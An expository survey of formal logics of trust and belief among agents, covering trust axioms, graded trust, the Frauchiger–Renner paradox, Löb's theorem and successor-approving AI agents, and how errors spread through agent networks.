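Dastani and colleagues wanted a logic in which an agent could acquire trust. In their example, an agent manages a portfolio and needs the current interest rate. It has found three financial web services and doesn't know which to trust, but it does know the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar. So it first asks each service for the exchange rate.

Let Q_ij φ mean that i has asked j a question to which φ is a possible answer. Two axioms turn the reply into trust or distrust:

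- (Q_ij φ ∧ B_i φ ∧ B_i Inf_ji φ) → T_ij φ
- (Q_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ B_i Inf_ji φ) → ¬T_ij φ

The axiom about distrust adds nothing to BIT. An agent that believes ¬φ does not believe φ, so if it also believes that j told it φ, Liau's central axiom already implies that it does not trust j on φ. The axiom about trust is new, but it only adds trust in j on propositions the agent already believes.

Dastani and colleagues add topics to extend trust from the exchange rate to the interest rate. If every topic of φ is also a topic of ψ, then T_ij φ → T_ij ψ. Both rates belong to the single topic "financial information", so a service that gives the right exchange rate also gains the agent's trust on the interest rate. The agent then believes whatever interest rate the service reports.

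This makes trust very easy to earn. It also implies that a service never has a mixed record. Suppose a service gives the right exchange rate but an interest rate that the agent knows is wrong. The right answer means that the agent trusts the service on the whole topic, and the wrong answer means that it doesn't trust the service on the interest rate, which is a contradiction. The principles would therefore work better as rules of thumb than as axioms, so that a later answer could override them.

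Dastani and colleagues acknowledge that one correct answer does not always justify trust. For example, a teacher who hears one in an exam does not start trusting the student on the remaining questions. They also acknowledge assuming that the service has nothing to gain from seeming trustworthy when it is not. A dishonest service could answer the easy question correctly and lie about the one that matters. The designer must also supply the topics and enough true beliefs to test the services.

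### Expertise as a fact about the source

Whether i trusts j is a fact about i, but Singleton's *A Logic of Expertise* (2021) treats expertise as a fact about the source alone. A source has expertise on φ if, in every possible world, it can correctly determine whether φ is true. In terms of knowledge, this means that the source knows φ in every world where φ is true.

It follows that an expert on φ is also an expert on ¬φ, and that an expert on two propositions is an expert on their conjunction. These closure conditions are sensible for a subject someone has mastered, but Liau's lists do not have to meet them.

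A receiver can also use the logic to work out what to keep from a false report. In Singleton's example, an economist with no expertise in medicine states that mass vaccination will help the economy recover and that the vaccine causes health problems. Suppose the economy does recover and the vaccine causes no health problems. The statement as a whole is false, but it becomes true when weakened to the part within the economist's expertise. Singleton calls such a statement sound. If a statement is sound, any consequence of it that the source is an expert on is true, so the receiver may conclude that the economy will recover.

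A statement is sound if the source does not know it to be false. The receiver needs some assurance of this beyond the source's expertise, because an expert can lie. The receiver also has to know where that expertise ends, and an economist's confident remark about medicine does not show this.

Expertise in this sense is also extremely demanding. In the flooded world w2, the scout wrongly believes that the bridge is open, so it is not an expert on the bridge in any world. The logic cannot represent an expert that is nearly always right, though most of the sources we rely on are like this.

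### Degrees of trust

BIT can produce contradictory beliefs when two trusted sources disagree. If i trusts j on φ and k on ¬φ, and believes that j has told it φ and k has told it ¬φ, then i would have to believe both φ and ¬φ. Lorini and colleagues avoid this by letting trust and belief vary in strength. Their logic also names the speaker of each announcement.

Each agent gives each world a number, from 0 to some maximum such as 5, for how surprising that world would be. At least one world that the agent considers possible gets 0. The strength of the agent's belief in φ is the lowest number it gives to any world where φ is false. If the lowest number Bill gives to any world where the share doesn't rise is 3, he believes with strength 3 that it will rise.

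When a source announces φ and the receiver trusts it on φ to degree α, the receiver revises its degrees of belief by one of two policies. If the receiver does not trust the source, its degrees of belief stay the same.

- **Additive.** The receiver lowers all the φ-worlds by the same amount, until the least surprising of them is at 0, and raises every ¬φ-world by α.
- **Compensatory.** The receiver lowers the φ-worlds by α, stopping at 0. It raises the ¬φ-worlds by α only if it did not already believe ¬φ.

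Suppose Bill has no opinion about the share. He trusts Mary to degree 3 and a second broker, Jack, to degree 1, whichever answer they give.

| What Bill hears, in order | Belief under the additive policy | Belief under the compensatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mary: "rise". Jack: "rise". | rise, strength 4 | rise, strength 4 |
| Mary: "rise". Jack: "no rise". | no rise, strength 1 | rise, strength 2 |
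| Jack: "no rise". Mary: "rise". | rise, strength 3 | no opinion |

Under the additive policy, Bill always adopts the opinion of the last trusted speaker, so Jack can overturn the opinion of a broker whom Bill trusts three times as much. The compensatory policy works better in the second row, where Jack's dissent reduces Bill's confidence from 3 to 2. But the result still depends on the order of the statements. The last two rows contain the same evidence, yet Bill believes that the share will rise in one and has no opinion in the other, because Mary's statement only cancels Jack's.

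Under the additive policy, repetition counts as new evidence. When several sources announce the same fact, the policy adds up Bill's degrees of trust in them, and the theorem does not require the sources to be different. Jack can therefore take Bill from no opinion to the greatest possible certainty by saying "rise" five times, even though Bill hardly trusts him. The same happens if five brokers have all copied one newsletter. The logic cannot detect this double counting because it keeps only the total.

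The degrees of trust never change on their own. Even if the share falls, Bill still trusts Jack to degree 1 the next time. Someone has to set the degrees at the start, adjust them by hand, and choose the policy.

### The judge and the two witnesses

Sources can also cause trouble without contradicting each other. *Logics for Agents with Bounded Rationality* (Huang, 1994) analyses a case that W. J. Schoenmakers described in 1986. A judge hears two honest witnesses separately. One says that p is true, and the other says that if p is true, then q is true. The judge believes both and concludes that q is true, although both witnesses are convinced that it is false.

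The witness who said p believes p and ¬q. The witness who said p → q accepts the conditional because of a belief that p is false. Neither witness lied or was asked about q, and their two statements are consistent.

Liau's conditions on trust do not protect the judge, because belief spreads to logical consequences even when trust does not. She may trust one witness on p and the other on p → q, and trust nobody on q. The central axiom gives her a belief in p and a belief in p → q, and axiom K then gives her a belief in q.

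Huang asks when a receiver can combine statements without this risk. He calls a consistent set of statements absolutely safe if, whatever else the honest and consistent informants may believe, they can never all reject something that follows from the set. His triviality theorem says that a set is absolutely safe only if one informant's statement already implies all the others. The proof is short:

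1. Let χ be the conjunction of all the statements, and suppose that no single statement implies χ.
2. Then each informant's statement is consistent with ¬χ, so each informant may honestly believe its own statement together with ¬χ.
3. The receiver concludes χ, and every informant rejects it.

If one informant's statement implies all the others, that informant believes everything the receiver can conclude, so the receiver could have listened to that informant alone. Whenever combining statements lets the receiver conclude more than any single source could have told it, there is some risk that the receiver will reach a conclusion that all the sources reject.

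Huang also shows that, given what the informants actually believe, a combination is safe exactly when at least one informant's full set of beliefs is consistent with all the statements together. The judge could have checked this by reading both statements back to each witness, but such a check is rarely possible for a database whose entries were collected years ago.

Safety in this sense means agreement with a source, not truth. Both witnesses could be wrong about q. The judge no longer has any witness who would support her conclusion, and she does not know it.

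Huang recommends that a receiver take in information in two stages. It first files a claim as something believed on behalf of j, and only later decides whether to believe it itself. The filing depends on a relation "i relies on j about φ". He tried to define this relation by applying the trust axiom to φ and ¬φ alone:

(B_i B_j φ → B_i φ) ∧ (B_i B_j ¬φ → B_i ¬φ).

The definition fails because i can satisfy it for p and for q but not for p ∧ q. Suppose i thinks that j has no opinion on p or on q but believes that p ∧ q is false, and i does not itself believe that p ∧ q is false. Then i relies on j about p and about q only because there is nothing to take over, and it does not rely on j about p ∧ q. Huang therefore assumes that somebody has fixed the basic reliance relations before the reasoning starts.

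For the second stage, he proposes a strategy that ranks agents by who relies on whom. An "authority" relies only on itself, and others rely on it. If i relies on j and the two disagree, i adopts j's view when j is an authority. When both are "experts", who rely on themselves and on others, i gives up its own view without adopting j's. This strategy rewards confidence and popularity, because an agent that never consults anyone and has persuaded others to rely on it ranks highest even if it has never been right.

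### Trusting data

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that there had been two explosions in the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army later claimed responsibility. Two minutes after the tweet, the S&P 500 share index had fallen by 0.95 per cent, a loss of $136.5 billion. One trader blamed programs that monitor news sites and sell automatically.

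*Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (Jiang, Naumov and Zhang, 2025) uses this case to introduce a logic in which agents trust data and not other agents. A dataset is a set of variables, such as the text of a tweet. The formula B_X^T φ means "if dataset T is trusted, dataset X informs the belief φ". Each world settles the value of every variable and whether the variable is trustworthy there, meaning that it reflects the facts. B_X^T φ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world that agrees with w on all the data in X and in which everything in T is trustworthy.

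For the tweet, t, three worlds are enough:

| World | The White House | The tweet | Is t trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | safe | reports a wedding | yes |
| w2 (actual) | safe | reports explosions | no |
| w3 | attacked | reports explosions | yes |

A program that reads the tweet can rule out w1. If it trusts t, it also sets aside w2, where t is not trustworthy. Only w3 is left, so it believes that the White House has been attacked and that the economy will suffer. The operator does not mention any particular agent, so all programs that read and trust the same feed form the same belief at once.

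The logic published in 2025 extends an earlier static one with an operator [X]φ, which means that φ is true after X becomes public. The operator lets the logic distinguish what agents believe before and after the tweet. Before the tweet appears, a program that trusts the account considers w1 and w3 possible, so it does not expect that it will predict a slump afterwards. The hackers already know the text, so they can work out what everyone who trusts the account will believe once the tweet is out.

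The logic has a Trust axiom:

B_X^T(B_Y^T φ → φ).

Someone who trusts T believes that any belief based on trust in T is true, whatever data Y it draws on. They consider only worlds where T is trustworthy, and each such world is itself among the worlds that determine whether B_Y^T φ is true at that world. So if B_Y^T φ is true at one of these worlds, φ is true there too. This is the earlier result about infallible sources, restated as an axiom about data.

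It does less harm here because T is written into the operator, where a modeller can change it. When T is empty, B_X^∅ φ means that anyone who has the data X knows φ, and only this form guarantees that φ is true. The same model can therefore show what the trading programs believe, what they know, and which trusted dataset accounts for the difference.

Trusting more data never removes a belief in this logic. If B_X^T φ is true, it stays true when we add variables to X or to T. Suppose a reporter outside the White House can see that it is undamaged but still trusts the tweet. No world is consistent with both what the reporter sees and the tweet being trustworthy, so the reporter believes every statement, including contradictions. Jiang and colleagues say that the trusted set must then change, but how to change it is outside the scope of their work.

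## Chains and circles of trust that end in contradiction

A belief often reaches its final receiver through several agents. In *Inadequacy of Modal Logic in Quantum Settings*, Nuriya Nurgalieva and Lídia del Rio describe a newspaper editor who trusts one of her journalists. He in turn trusts a secret source inside a criminal organisation. Let i be the editor, j the journalist and k the source, and suppose the editor believes that the journalist believes that the source believes φ, written B_i B_j B_k φ. She can shorten this formula in two ways:

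- **From the inside.** If i believes that j trusts k, B_i B_j B_k φ gives B_i B_j φ. Her own trust in j then gives B_i φ.
- **From the outside.** If i applies her trust in j to the formula B_k φ, she gets B_i B_k φ. She now agrees with the journalist about what the source believes, but to get any further she would have to trust the source herself.

If the source phones the editor directly, the editor believes that the source believes φ (B_i B_k φ). She doesn't know that he is the journalist's source, so she has no reason to believe him. Nurgalieva and del Rio conclude that trust is not transitive.

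Their conclusion depends on what the editor doesn't know. An earlier section showed that, in KD45, an agent that trusts a source without limit believes the source is infallible. Suppose the editor learns that the journalist trusts the source in this way:

1. B_i B_j(B_k φ → φ), because i believes that j takes k to be infallible.
2. B_i(B_k φ → φ), by i's trust in j.
3. B_i B_k φ → B_i φ, by axiom K.

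The editor now trusts the source as well. In Nurgalieva and del Rio's logic, all agents know who trusts whom, and axiom 5 still holds when trust replaces the truth axiom. Trust is therefore transitive in their logic after all.

The example works better if trust covers only particular facts. The editor may trust the journalist on whether a minister took a bribe, and believe that the journalist trusts the source on this too. If the source tells the editor about the bribe before telling the journalist, the journalist has no belief for her to adopt, so she can conclude nothing.

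### Four agents and three certain inferences

The Frauchiger–Renner thought experiment tests what happens when agents pass on conclusions that each of them regards as certain. Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner presented it in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself* (2016). It has four agents:

1. Alice measures a particle and sees 0 with probability 1/3 or 1 with probability 2/3. She then prepares a second particle and sends it to Bob. If she saw 0, Bob is sure to see 0. If she saw 1, he is equally likely to see 0 or 1.
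2. Bob measures the second particle.
3. Ursula measures Alice's entire laboratory, including Alice's memory, and gets "ok" or "fail".
4. Wigner measures Bob's entire laboratory in the same way.
5. Ursula and Wigner compare results. If both got "ok", they stop. Otherwise they reset everything and start again.

The calculation needs only one idea from physics. Quantum theory assigns each combination of results an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability. After step 2, someone outside both laboratories would assign these amplitudes:

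| | Bob saw 0 | Bob saw 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice saw 0 | 1/√3 | 0 |
| Alice saw 1 | 1/√3 | 1/√3 |

Amplitudes can cancel, which probabilities cannot. To find the amplitude for Ursula's "ok", subtract the second row from the first and divide by √2. For Wigner's "ok", subtract the second column from the first and divide by √2. ("Fail" works the same way with addition.) Three inferences follow:

- **Ursula:** "If I get 'ok', Bob saw 1." Subtracting the rows leaves 0 in the column where Bob saw 0.
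- **Bob:** "If I see 1, Alice saw 1." The other entry in his column is 0.
- **Alice:** "If I see 1, Wigner will get 'fail'." Subtracting the columns leaves 0 in the row where Alice saw 1.

After both subtractions, the amplitude for two "ok"s is (1/√3 − 0 − 1/√3 + 1/√3)/2 = 1/(2√3). The probability is the square of this, 1/12, so the experiment stops after 12 rounds on average.

In the round when the experiment stops, Ursula and Wigner both get "ok". Ursula's "ok" implies that Bob saw 1, which implies that Alice saw 1. But if Alice saw 1, Wigner must get "fail", which contradicts his "ok".

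To see where trust comes in, we can write the argument with belief operators. Ursula is certain that Bob saw 1, and she can reconstruct how he would reason about Alice:

1. B_Ursula B_Bob B_Alice(Wigner gets "fail").
2. B_Ursula B_Bob(Wigner gets "fail"), because Bob trusts Alice.
3. B_Ursula(Wigner gets "fail"), because Ursula trusts Bob.
4. B_Wigner B_Ursula(Wigner gets "fail"), because Ursula tells Wigner her result and he can follow her reasoning.
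5. B_Wigner(Wigner gets "fail"), because Wigner trusts Ursula.

Wigner is also certain that he got "ok", so his beliefs are inconsistent.

Steps 2 and 3 shorten the chain from the inside, so Alice's conclusion reaches Ursula through Bob. Nurgalieva and del Rio point out that Ursula can therefore regard Alice as a physical system with no beliefs of her own. Their list of who trusts whom also includes Alice's trust in Wigner, which closes a circle, but their proof derives the contradiction from the chain alone.

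### The assumptions behind the contradiction

Frauchiger and Renner claimed that three assumptions, Q, C and S, cannot all hold. Nurgalieva and del Rio found that the proof also uses a fourth, U.

| Assumption | What it says |
|---|---|
| Q (quantum theory) | If quantum theory gives an outcome probability 1, an agent may be certain of it |
| C (consistency) | If an agent is certain that another agent, using the same theory, is certain of an outcome, the first may be certain of it too |
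| S (single outcomes) | No agent is certain both that a measurement has a given outcome and that it does not |
| U (reversible evolution) | An agent may describe another agent's measurement as a reversible physical process |

C is the trust axiom for the outcomes of measurements. Limiting trust to plain facts therefore does not block the argument.

Assumption U allows the amplitudes to cancel. If Alice sees 1 and describes Bob's measurement as irreversible, they can no longer cancel. She gives Wigner's "ok" a probability of 1/2, so she can't predict "fail". In collapse theories, which hold that large systems don't evolve reversibly, Q, C and S can all be true without contradiction.

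Nurgalieva and del Rio looked for a logic that avoids the paradox. Replacing the truth axiom with trust was not enough, since the derivation above uses only trust. They then attached a context to each statement, recording which agent made it and whether that agent was describing their own experience or the whole laboratory from outside. Agents may combine two statements only if their contexts match, which prevents the contradiction.

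It also stops a lot of ordinary reasoning. If Bob tells Alice that her hat is red, she can conclude only that it is red according to Bob. Trust would let her conclude that it is red, but it would also let the four agents adopt each other's conclusions as their own, and the paradox would return. Nurgalieva and del Rio therefore left open the problem of finding conditions for valid trust that allow Alice's inference but exclude those of the agents in the experiment.

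### Should we blame trust?

Some physicists reject C. According to Nurgalieva and del Rio, Jeffrey Bub argues that we must analyse the experiment from a single observer's perspective, so the other observers' results never enter the calculation. Andrea Di Biagio and Carlo Rovelli hold that a measurement result is a fact relative to the observer who obtained it. Someone else can rely on the result only once contact with the environment has made it stable for them too, which has not happened for sealed laboratories.

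*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (2024) adds an argument against C from outside quantum theory. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. According to the paper, Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, while an outsider who hasn't met her should give it 1/2. An outsider who learned her answer would be wrong to adopt it, which contradicts the version of C for probabilities. Philosophers still dispute what Beauty's answer should be.

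But it doesn't settle the matter, because Beauty and the outsider agree as soon as they meet. *A refined Frauchiger–Renner paradox based on strong contextuality* (2024) derives a contradiction from a weaker assumption, which requires agreement only between agents who can meet and tell each other their predictions, so no one has to trust an agent in a sealed laboratory. Anyone who blames the contradiction on trust must therefore also deny that agents who meet and share their predictions will agree. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) suggests that one way to accept this is to give up the idea that an observed event is a fact for everyone.

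*The Contextual Modal Logic of a Wigner's Friend Generalization* (2026) also uses a more limited form of trust, between agents whose measurements are compatible, and still proves the Frauchiger–Renner result.

### Should we blame the physics or the logic?

In *Quantum information vs. epistemic logic*, Boge (2019) thinks U is a better candidate than modal logic. Alice predicts "fail" using a description of Bob's particle that leaves out its correlations with her own laboratory. Ursula measures that laboratory before Wigner makes his measurement. Richard Healey argues that Alice may use her description only if such correlations are negligible, and here they are not.

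Other interpretations of quantum theory give a similar answer. In many-worlds theories, Alice should describe her own evolution as part of the experiment. In Bohmian mechanics, she has a definite result but also keeps track of the wave that guides all the particles. That wave allows rounds in which she sees 1 and Wigner gets "ok", so she would not make the prediction that leads to the contradiction.

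Boge also examines the logic of certainty. Like Hintikka's transmissibility principle, C follows from the axioms for knowledge but not from those for belief. Someone who interprets certainty as belief can therefore reject C and say that Alice was wrong about Wigner.

Boge then offers a second theorem, meant to rule out this escape by deriving a contradiction in KD45 without C. The proof does not succeed, because it does not separate what Wigner could predict before the experiment from what he knows afterwards. It assumes that he considers "ok" possible in every world, because "ok" had some probability before the experiment. It also assumes that in a world where he has seen "fail", he is certain that he did not get "ok". The same two assumptions would also produce a contradiction when someone tosses a coin and looks at it.

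*Reasoning across spacelike surfaces in the Frauchiger-Renner thought experiment* (2025) locates the error in how the agents combine their inferences. A spacelike surface is a slice through space and time whose events could all count as simultaneous for some observer. According to the paper, the inferences belong to different slices, so the agents cannot validly chain them together.

### Why the inferences do not fit together

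The experiment involves four results, Alice's, Bob's, Ursula's and Wigner's, but nobody can collect them all in one round. Ursula's measurement disturbs Alice's record, and Wigner's disturbs Bob's. Quantum theory makes predictions for four pairs:

| Pair of results | What quantum theory says |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | Bob never sees 1 when Alice sees 0 |
| Ursula and Bob | Ursula never gets "ok" when Bob sees 0 |
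| Alice and Wigner | Wigner never gets "ok" when Alice sees 1 |
| Ursula and Wigner | Both get "ok" in 1/12 of rounds |

Each row is consistent on its own, but in the rounds that the last row describes, no set of four results satisfies the other three rows. Physicists call this logical contextuality. Measurements that can be made together have consistent results, but some of those results cannot be part of any consistent set of results for all the measurements.

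*Wigner and friends, a map is not the territory!* made this connection in 2023 by translating the agents into measurements. It finds logical contextuality in the Frauchiger–Renner experiment but none in Wigner's original version, which produces no contradiction. It concludes, against Nurgalieva and del Rio, that modal logic is suitable for quantum settings. On this view, the contradiction arises because an unstated assumption about the knowledge the agents have in common leaves out possibilities they need.

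The paper also argues that trust is equivalent to the truth axiom in these cases, because a group of agents can't distinguish the limit of what they jointly know from the truth. But this equivalence requires an extra assumption about what the group can know. Without it, a planner and a scout can trust each other completely and still share a false belief about a bridge.

Nurgalieva and Vilasini (2025), in *Any theory that admits a Wigner's Friend type multi-agent paradox is logically contextual*, prove a general result that is not limited to quantum theory. If truthful agents reach a contradiction by reasoning about each other's measurements, the physical theory they use must be logically contextual, given these assumptions:

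- The agents all know that they use the same theory and the same description of the experiment.
- They combine knowledge only when their measurements are compatible.
- They ignore the labels that record how each of them described a measurement.
- No agent may reach contradictory conclusions about an outcome.

Nurgalieva and Vilasini also show that every such paradox with finitely many measurements has the structure of a liar cycle. In the simplest cycle, Alice says that Bob is lying and Bob says that Alice is telling the truth, so neither statement can consistently be true or false. In the Frauchiger–Renner version, the reasoning leads from Wigner's "ok" back to "not ok" only in the rounds where Ursula also gets "ok", so the contradiction appears only after the agents discard the other rounds.

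The labels in the third assumption record the Heisenberg cut, the line between what an agent treats as having a definite result and what it treats as a quantum system. In their inferences, Ursula treats Alice's laboratory as a quantum system and Bob's result as definite, while Alice treats her own result as definite and Bob's laboratory as a quantum system. If the agents keep these labels, they can't combine the two inferences, so no contradiction follows.

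Earlier work cited by Nurgalieva and Vilasini showed that agents can safely ignore the labels when nobody performs quantum operations on anyone else's laboratory. This largely answers the earlier challenge. Alice may accept Bob's report about her hat because nobody has treated Bob's memory as a quantum system.

In *Thought experiments in a quantum computer*, Nurgalieva, Mathis and colleagues (2022) describe software that simulates quantum thought experiments. The rules for combining beliefs are in a separate module, which users can change. They warn that quantum computers in a network might draw conflicting conclusions if they reasoned about each other using ordinary rules. A common precaution is to forbid a quantum computer from reasoning about a future measurement of its own memory, but they think this may be too restrictive.

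### When belief means proof

In KD45, circles of trust are consistent. Two robots can trust each other without limit, as the earlier failed-radio example showed, and so can any number of robots with identical beliefs. Circles become dangerous when agents can reason about proofs, including their own.

Suppose each agent believes exactly what it can prove from a fixed list of axioms that includes the basic laws of arithmetic. If we assign a number to every formula and proof, arithmetic can express "theory 1 proves φ" as a statement about numbers, written Prov_1 φ.

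Now suppose two such theories trust each other. For every φ, theory 1 proves Prov_2 φ → φ, and theory 2 proves Prov_1 φ → φ. The following holds for any φ:

1. Theory 2 proves Prov_1 φ → φ, by assumption.
2. Theory 1 proves Prov_2(Prov_1 φ → φ), because it can check the proof from step 1.
3. Theory 1 proves Prov_2(Prov_1 φ → φ) → (Prov_1 φ → φ), because it trusts theory 2.
4. Theory 1 proves Prov_1 φ → φ.

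Theory 1 trusts itself because it trusts a theory that trusts it. This makes it inconsistent, by a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that any system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that proves Prov φ → φ also proves φ. Since step 4 holds for every φ, theory 1 proves every statement, including 0 = 1. By the same argument, so does theory 2.

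The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. It says "if this theory proves me, then φ", so the theory proves that ψ is equivalent to Prov ψ → φ. Assume that the theory also proves Prov φ → φ. It then proves each of the following:

1. Prov ψ → Prov(Prov ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ.
2. Prov ψ → (Prov Prov ψ → Prov φ), by the provability version of axiom K.
3. Prov ψ → Prov Prov ψ, by the provability version of axiom 4.
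4. Prov ψ → Prov φ, from the last two steps.
5. Prov ψ → φ, by the assumption.
6. ψ, because step 5 is what ψ says.
7. Prov ψ, by necessitation, and therefore φ, by step 5.

The argument uses K, 4 and necessitation, all of which belong to KD45. But KD45 has no way to construct ψ, because its formulas can describe beliefs about beliefs but cannot refer to themselves. KD45 agents can therefore believe, without contradiction, that their own beliefs and each other's are correct.

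*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows how much this depends on the limited language. Adding self-referential sentences makes both KD45 and S5 inconsistent, even with a single agent. In KD45, B_i(B_i φ → φ) is already a theorem, and Löb's argument, carried out inside the agent's beliefs, turns it into B_i φ for every φ. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem and can still model knowledge and belief.

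One-way trust is safe if the theories are chosen well. For example, we can extend Peano arithmetic with the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ" for every φ, which gives a new theory that trusts Peano arithmetic. If the original axioms are true, the added ones are too, so the new theory is consistent. But if Peano arithmetic also trusted the new theory, the trust would be circular.

Longer circles fail in the same way. If theory 1 trusts theory 2 and theory 2 trusts theory 3, then theory 2's proof that theory 3 is trustworthy can be verified in theory 1, so theory 1 also trusts theory 3. Repeating this step around a circle leads back to the first theory, which then trusts itself.

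### Agents that approve their successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied Löb's theorem to a machine that builds its own replacement. In the paper, an agent is "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which can do the same in turn.

Suppose a machine takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list everything the successor will do, since the point is to let the successor decide. It can reason only in general terms:

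1. The successor will take an action only if it proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. If the successor proves this, it is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

Step 2 is the trust assumption. If the successor uses the same theory as the first machine, step 2 requires the first machine to trust that theory. By Löb's theorem, the first machine can prove step 2 for a given action only if it can already prove that the action achieves the goal, so it gains nothing by delegating.

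The first machine could trust a successor with a weaker theory, but that successor's own successor would need an even weaker theory. Each generation could prove less than the one before, which is a poor basis for self-improvement. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The same problem arises if a machine rewrites its own code. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by Nik Weaver, points out that such a machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the task as making sure an agent can trust its future selves, and places it alongside a human's task of building a trustworthy AI system. In both cases, the successor may be more capable than the agent that has to approve it.

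Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions that avoid the loss of strength. According to Weaver, these produce an infinite sequence of agents, each of which can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none of which falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. Weaver suggests another solution, in which the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then only has to approve particular conclusions, not grant general permission to act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the successor can't replace the original agent.

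In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard questions whether proof is the right standard. He observes that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning, not logic. An agent that proves something about the world must also start from assumed probabilities about its environment and the reliability of its memory, so Hibbard thinks its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good objection to proof as a guarantee of safety, but it does not explain how a statistical agent should decide whether to trust a successor.

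In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but say he didn't show that such agents would tile. They sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. These agents use versions of updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

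Recent work on self-improving systems also treats full certification as out of reach. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an earlier probabilistic method a partial way around the obstacle. It proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, without exact self-verification. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) says the older research aimed to find agents that can reason about their successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

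Approximate trust avoids Löb's theorem, but small doubts add up along a chain. Suppose each agent has a 99 per cent chance of choosing a sound successor, whatever happened in earlier generations. The chance that the first hundred choices are all sound is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

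## How one agent's error spreads through a group

Agents that pass beliefs to each other compound their mistakes much as a line of successors does, but usually through a network with branches and loops. We can trace where a mistake can spread by drawing a dot for each agent and an arrow from j to i whenever the inclusion axiom, B_j φ → B_i φ, holds. These arrows connect agents, unlike the accessibility arrows of earlier sections, which connect worlds. If arrows lead from agent 1 to agent 2 and from agent 2 to agent 3, then B_1 φ → B_2 φ and B_2 φ → B_3 φ together give B_1 φ → B_3 φ. Repeating this step shows that a false belief held by agent 1 spreads to every agent we can reach from 1 by following arrows.

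The axioms do not require agents who are unreachable from agent 1 to share its error. Suppose there are two worlds, and p is false at the actual one and true at the other. Agent 1 and every agent reachable from it consider only the other world possible, while the remaining agents consider both possible. All the relations satisfy KD45. Inclusion holds along every arrow, because no arrow leads from a reached agent to an unreached one. Only agent 1 and the agents reachable from it believe p.

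### A line and a hub

Suppose six robots are connected in one of four ways. One of them wrongly comes to believe that a bridge is open, and the others have no opinion about it yet. The table shows how many robots end up with the false belief, including the one that made the mistake.

| Who adopts from whom | Robot 1 makes the mistake | Another robot makes it | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|
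| Line: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 | 6 | 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 | 3.5 |
| Hub that only sends: the other five adopt from robot 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Hub that only receives: robot 1 adopts from the other five | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Hub that sends and receives | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A hub that only sends beliefs spreads only its own errors, but one that also receives them spreads every agent's. If each transfer takes one round, an error needs at most two rounds to reach any agent through this second kind of hub, compared with five to travel the length of the line.

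Corrections travel along the same arrows. Suppose robot 4 on the line has a water gauge showing that the bridge is closed. Strict inclusion would not let it disagree with robot 3, so assume the designers give priority to a robot's own instruments. Robots 4, 5 and 6 are then right, but robots 1, 2 and 3 stay wrong because no arrow leads back to them. With a two-way hub, the correction could reach every robot if the hub accepted it.

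Under Inclusion, one source is enough to pass on a belief. Smets has presented a logic of social networks in which agents adopt a behaviour only when a large enough group of their neighbours already has. Suppose, similarly, that each robot adopts a belief only when more than half of its sources hold it. The two-way hub then ignores a mistake made by only one of the other five robots, so the error doesn't spread. But the hub's own mistakes still reach everyone, since the hub is the only source for each of the others. The rule also makes no difference on the line, where no robot has more than one source.

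Copying leaves the average accuracy of beliefs unchanged, but it lets one mistake affect more robots. Suppose each of the six robots inspects a different bridge, and each inspection independently has a one in ten chance of producing a false belief. After sharing through the two-way hub, every robot has six beliefs, and on average one in ten is still false. But each mistake can now send six robots to a closed bridge instead of one. For a route that needs all six bridges, the chance that all six reports are correct is only 0.9^6, or 53 per cent.

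### One report by several routes

In KD45, an agent either believes a claim or does not. With probabilities, an error can also grow stronger as it spreads.

Suppose the planner starts with even odds that the bridge is open. The scout sends a report that is four times as likely if the bridge is open as if it is closed. By Bayes' rule, the planner multiplies its odds by 4, which gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. A relay robot then forwards the same report without saying where it came from. If the planner treats this as independent evidence, it multiplies its odds by 4 again.

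| Routes by which the report arrives | Odds if the planner treats them as independent | Probability that the bridge is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.98 |

The correct probability is 0.8 in every row because the planner has only one piece of evidence. In the last row, the planner expects to be wrong in about one case in 65 but will be wrong in one case in five.

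This double counting also makes the planner slow to change its mind. Suppose a water gauge gives a reading that is eight times as likely if the bridge is closed as if it is open. With one copy of the scout's report, the odds that the bridge is open become 4 to 8, so the planner should think it is probably closed. With two copies, the odds are 16 to 8, and the planner still thinks the bridge is probably open.

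In a loop, the repetition can go on indefinitely. Suppose the scout and the planner take turns sending each other their odds, and each multiplies its own odds by those it receives. The scout starts at 4 to 1 and the planner at even odds. After the first message the planner is at 4 to 1, after the second the scout is at 16 to 1, and after the third the planner is at 64 to 1. After the fifth, the planner is at 65,536 to 1, although the scout looked at the bridge only once.

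### Fusion with unknown correlation
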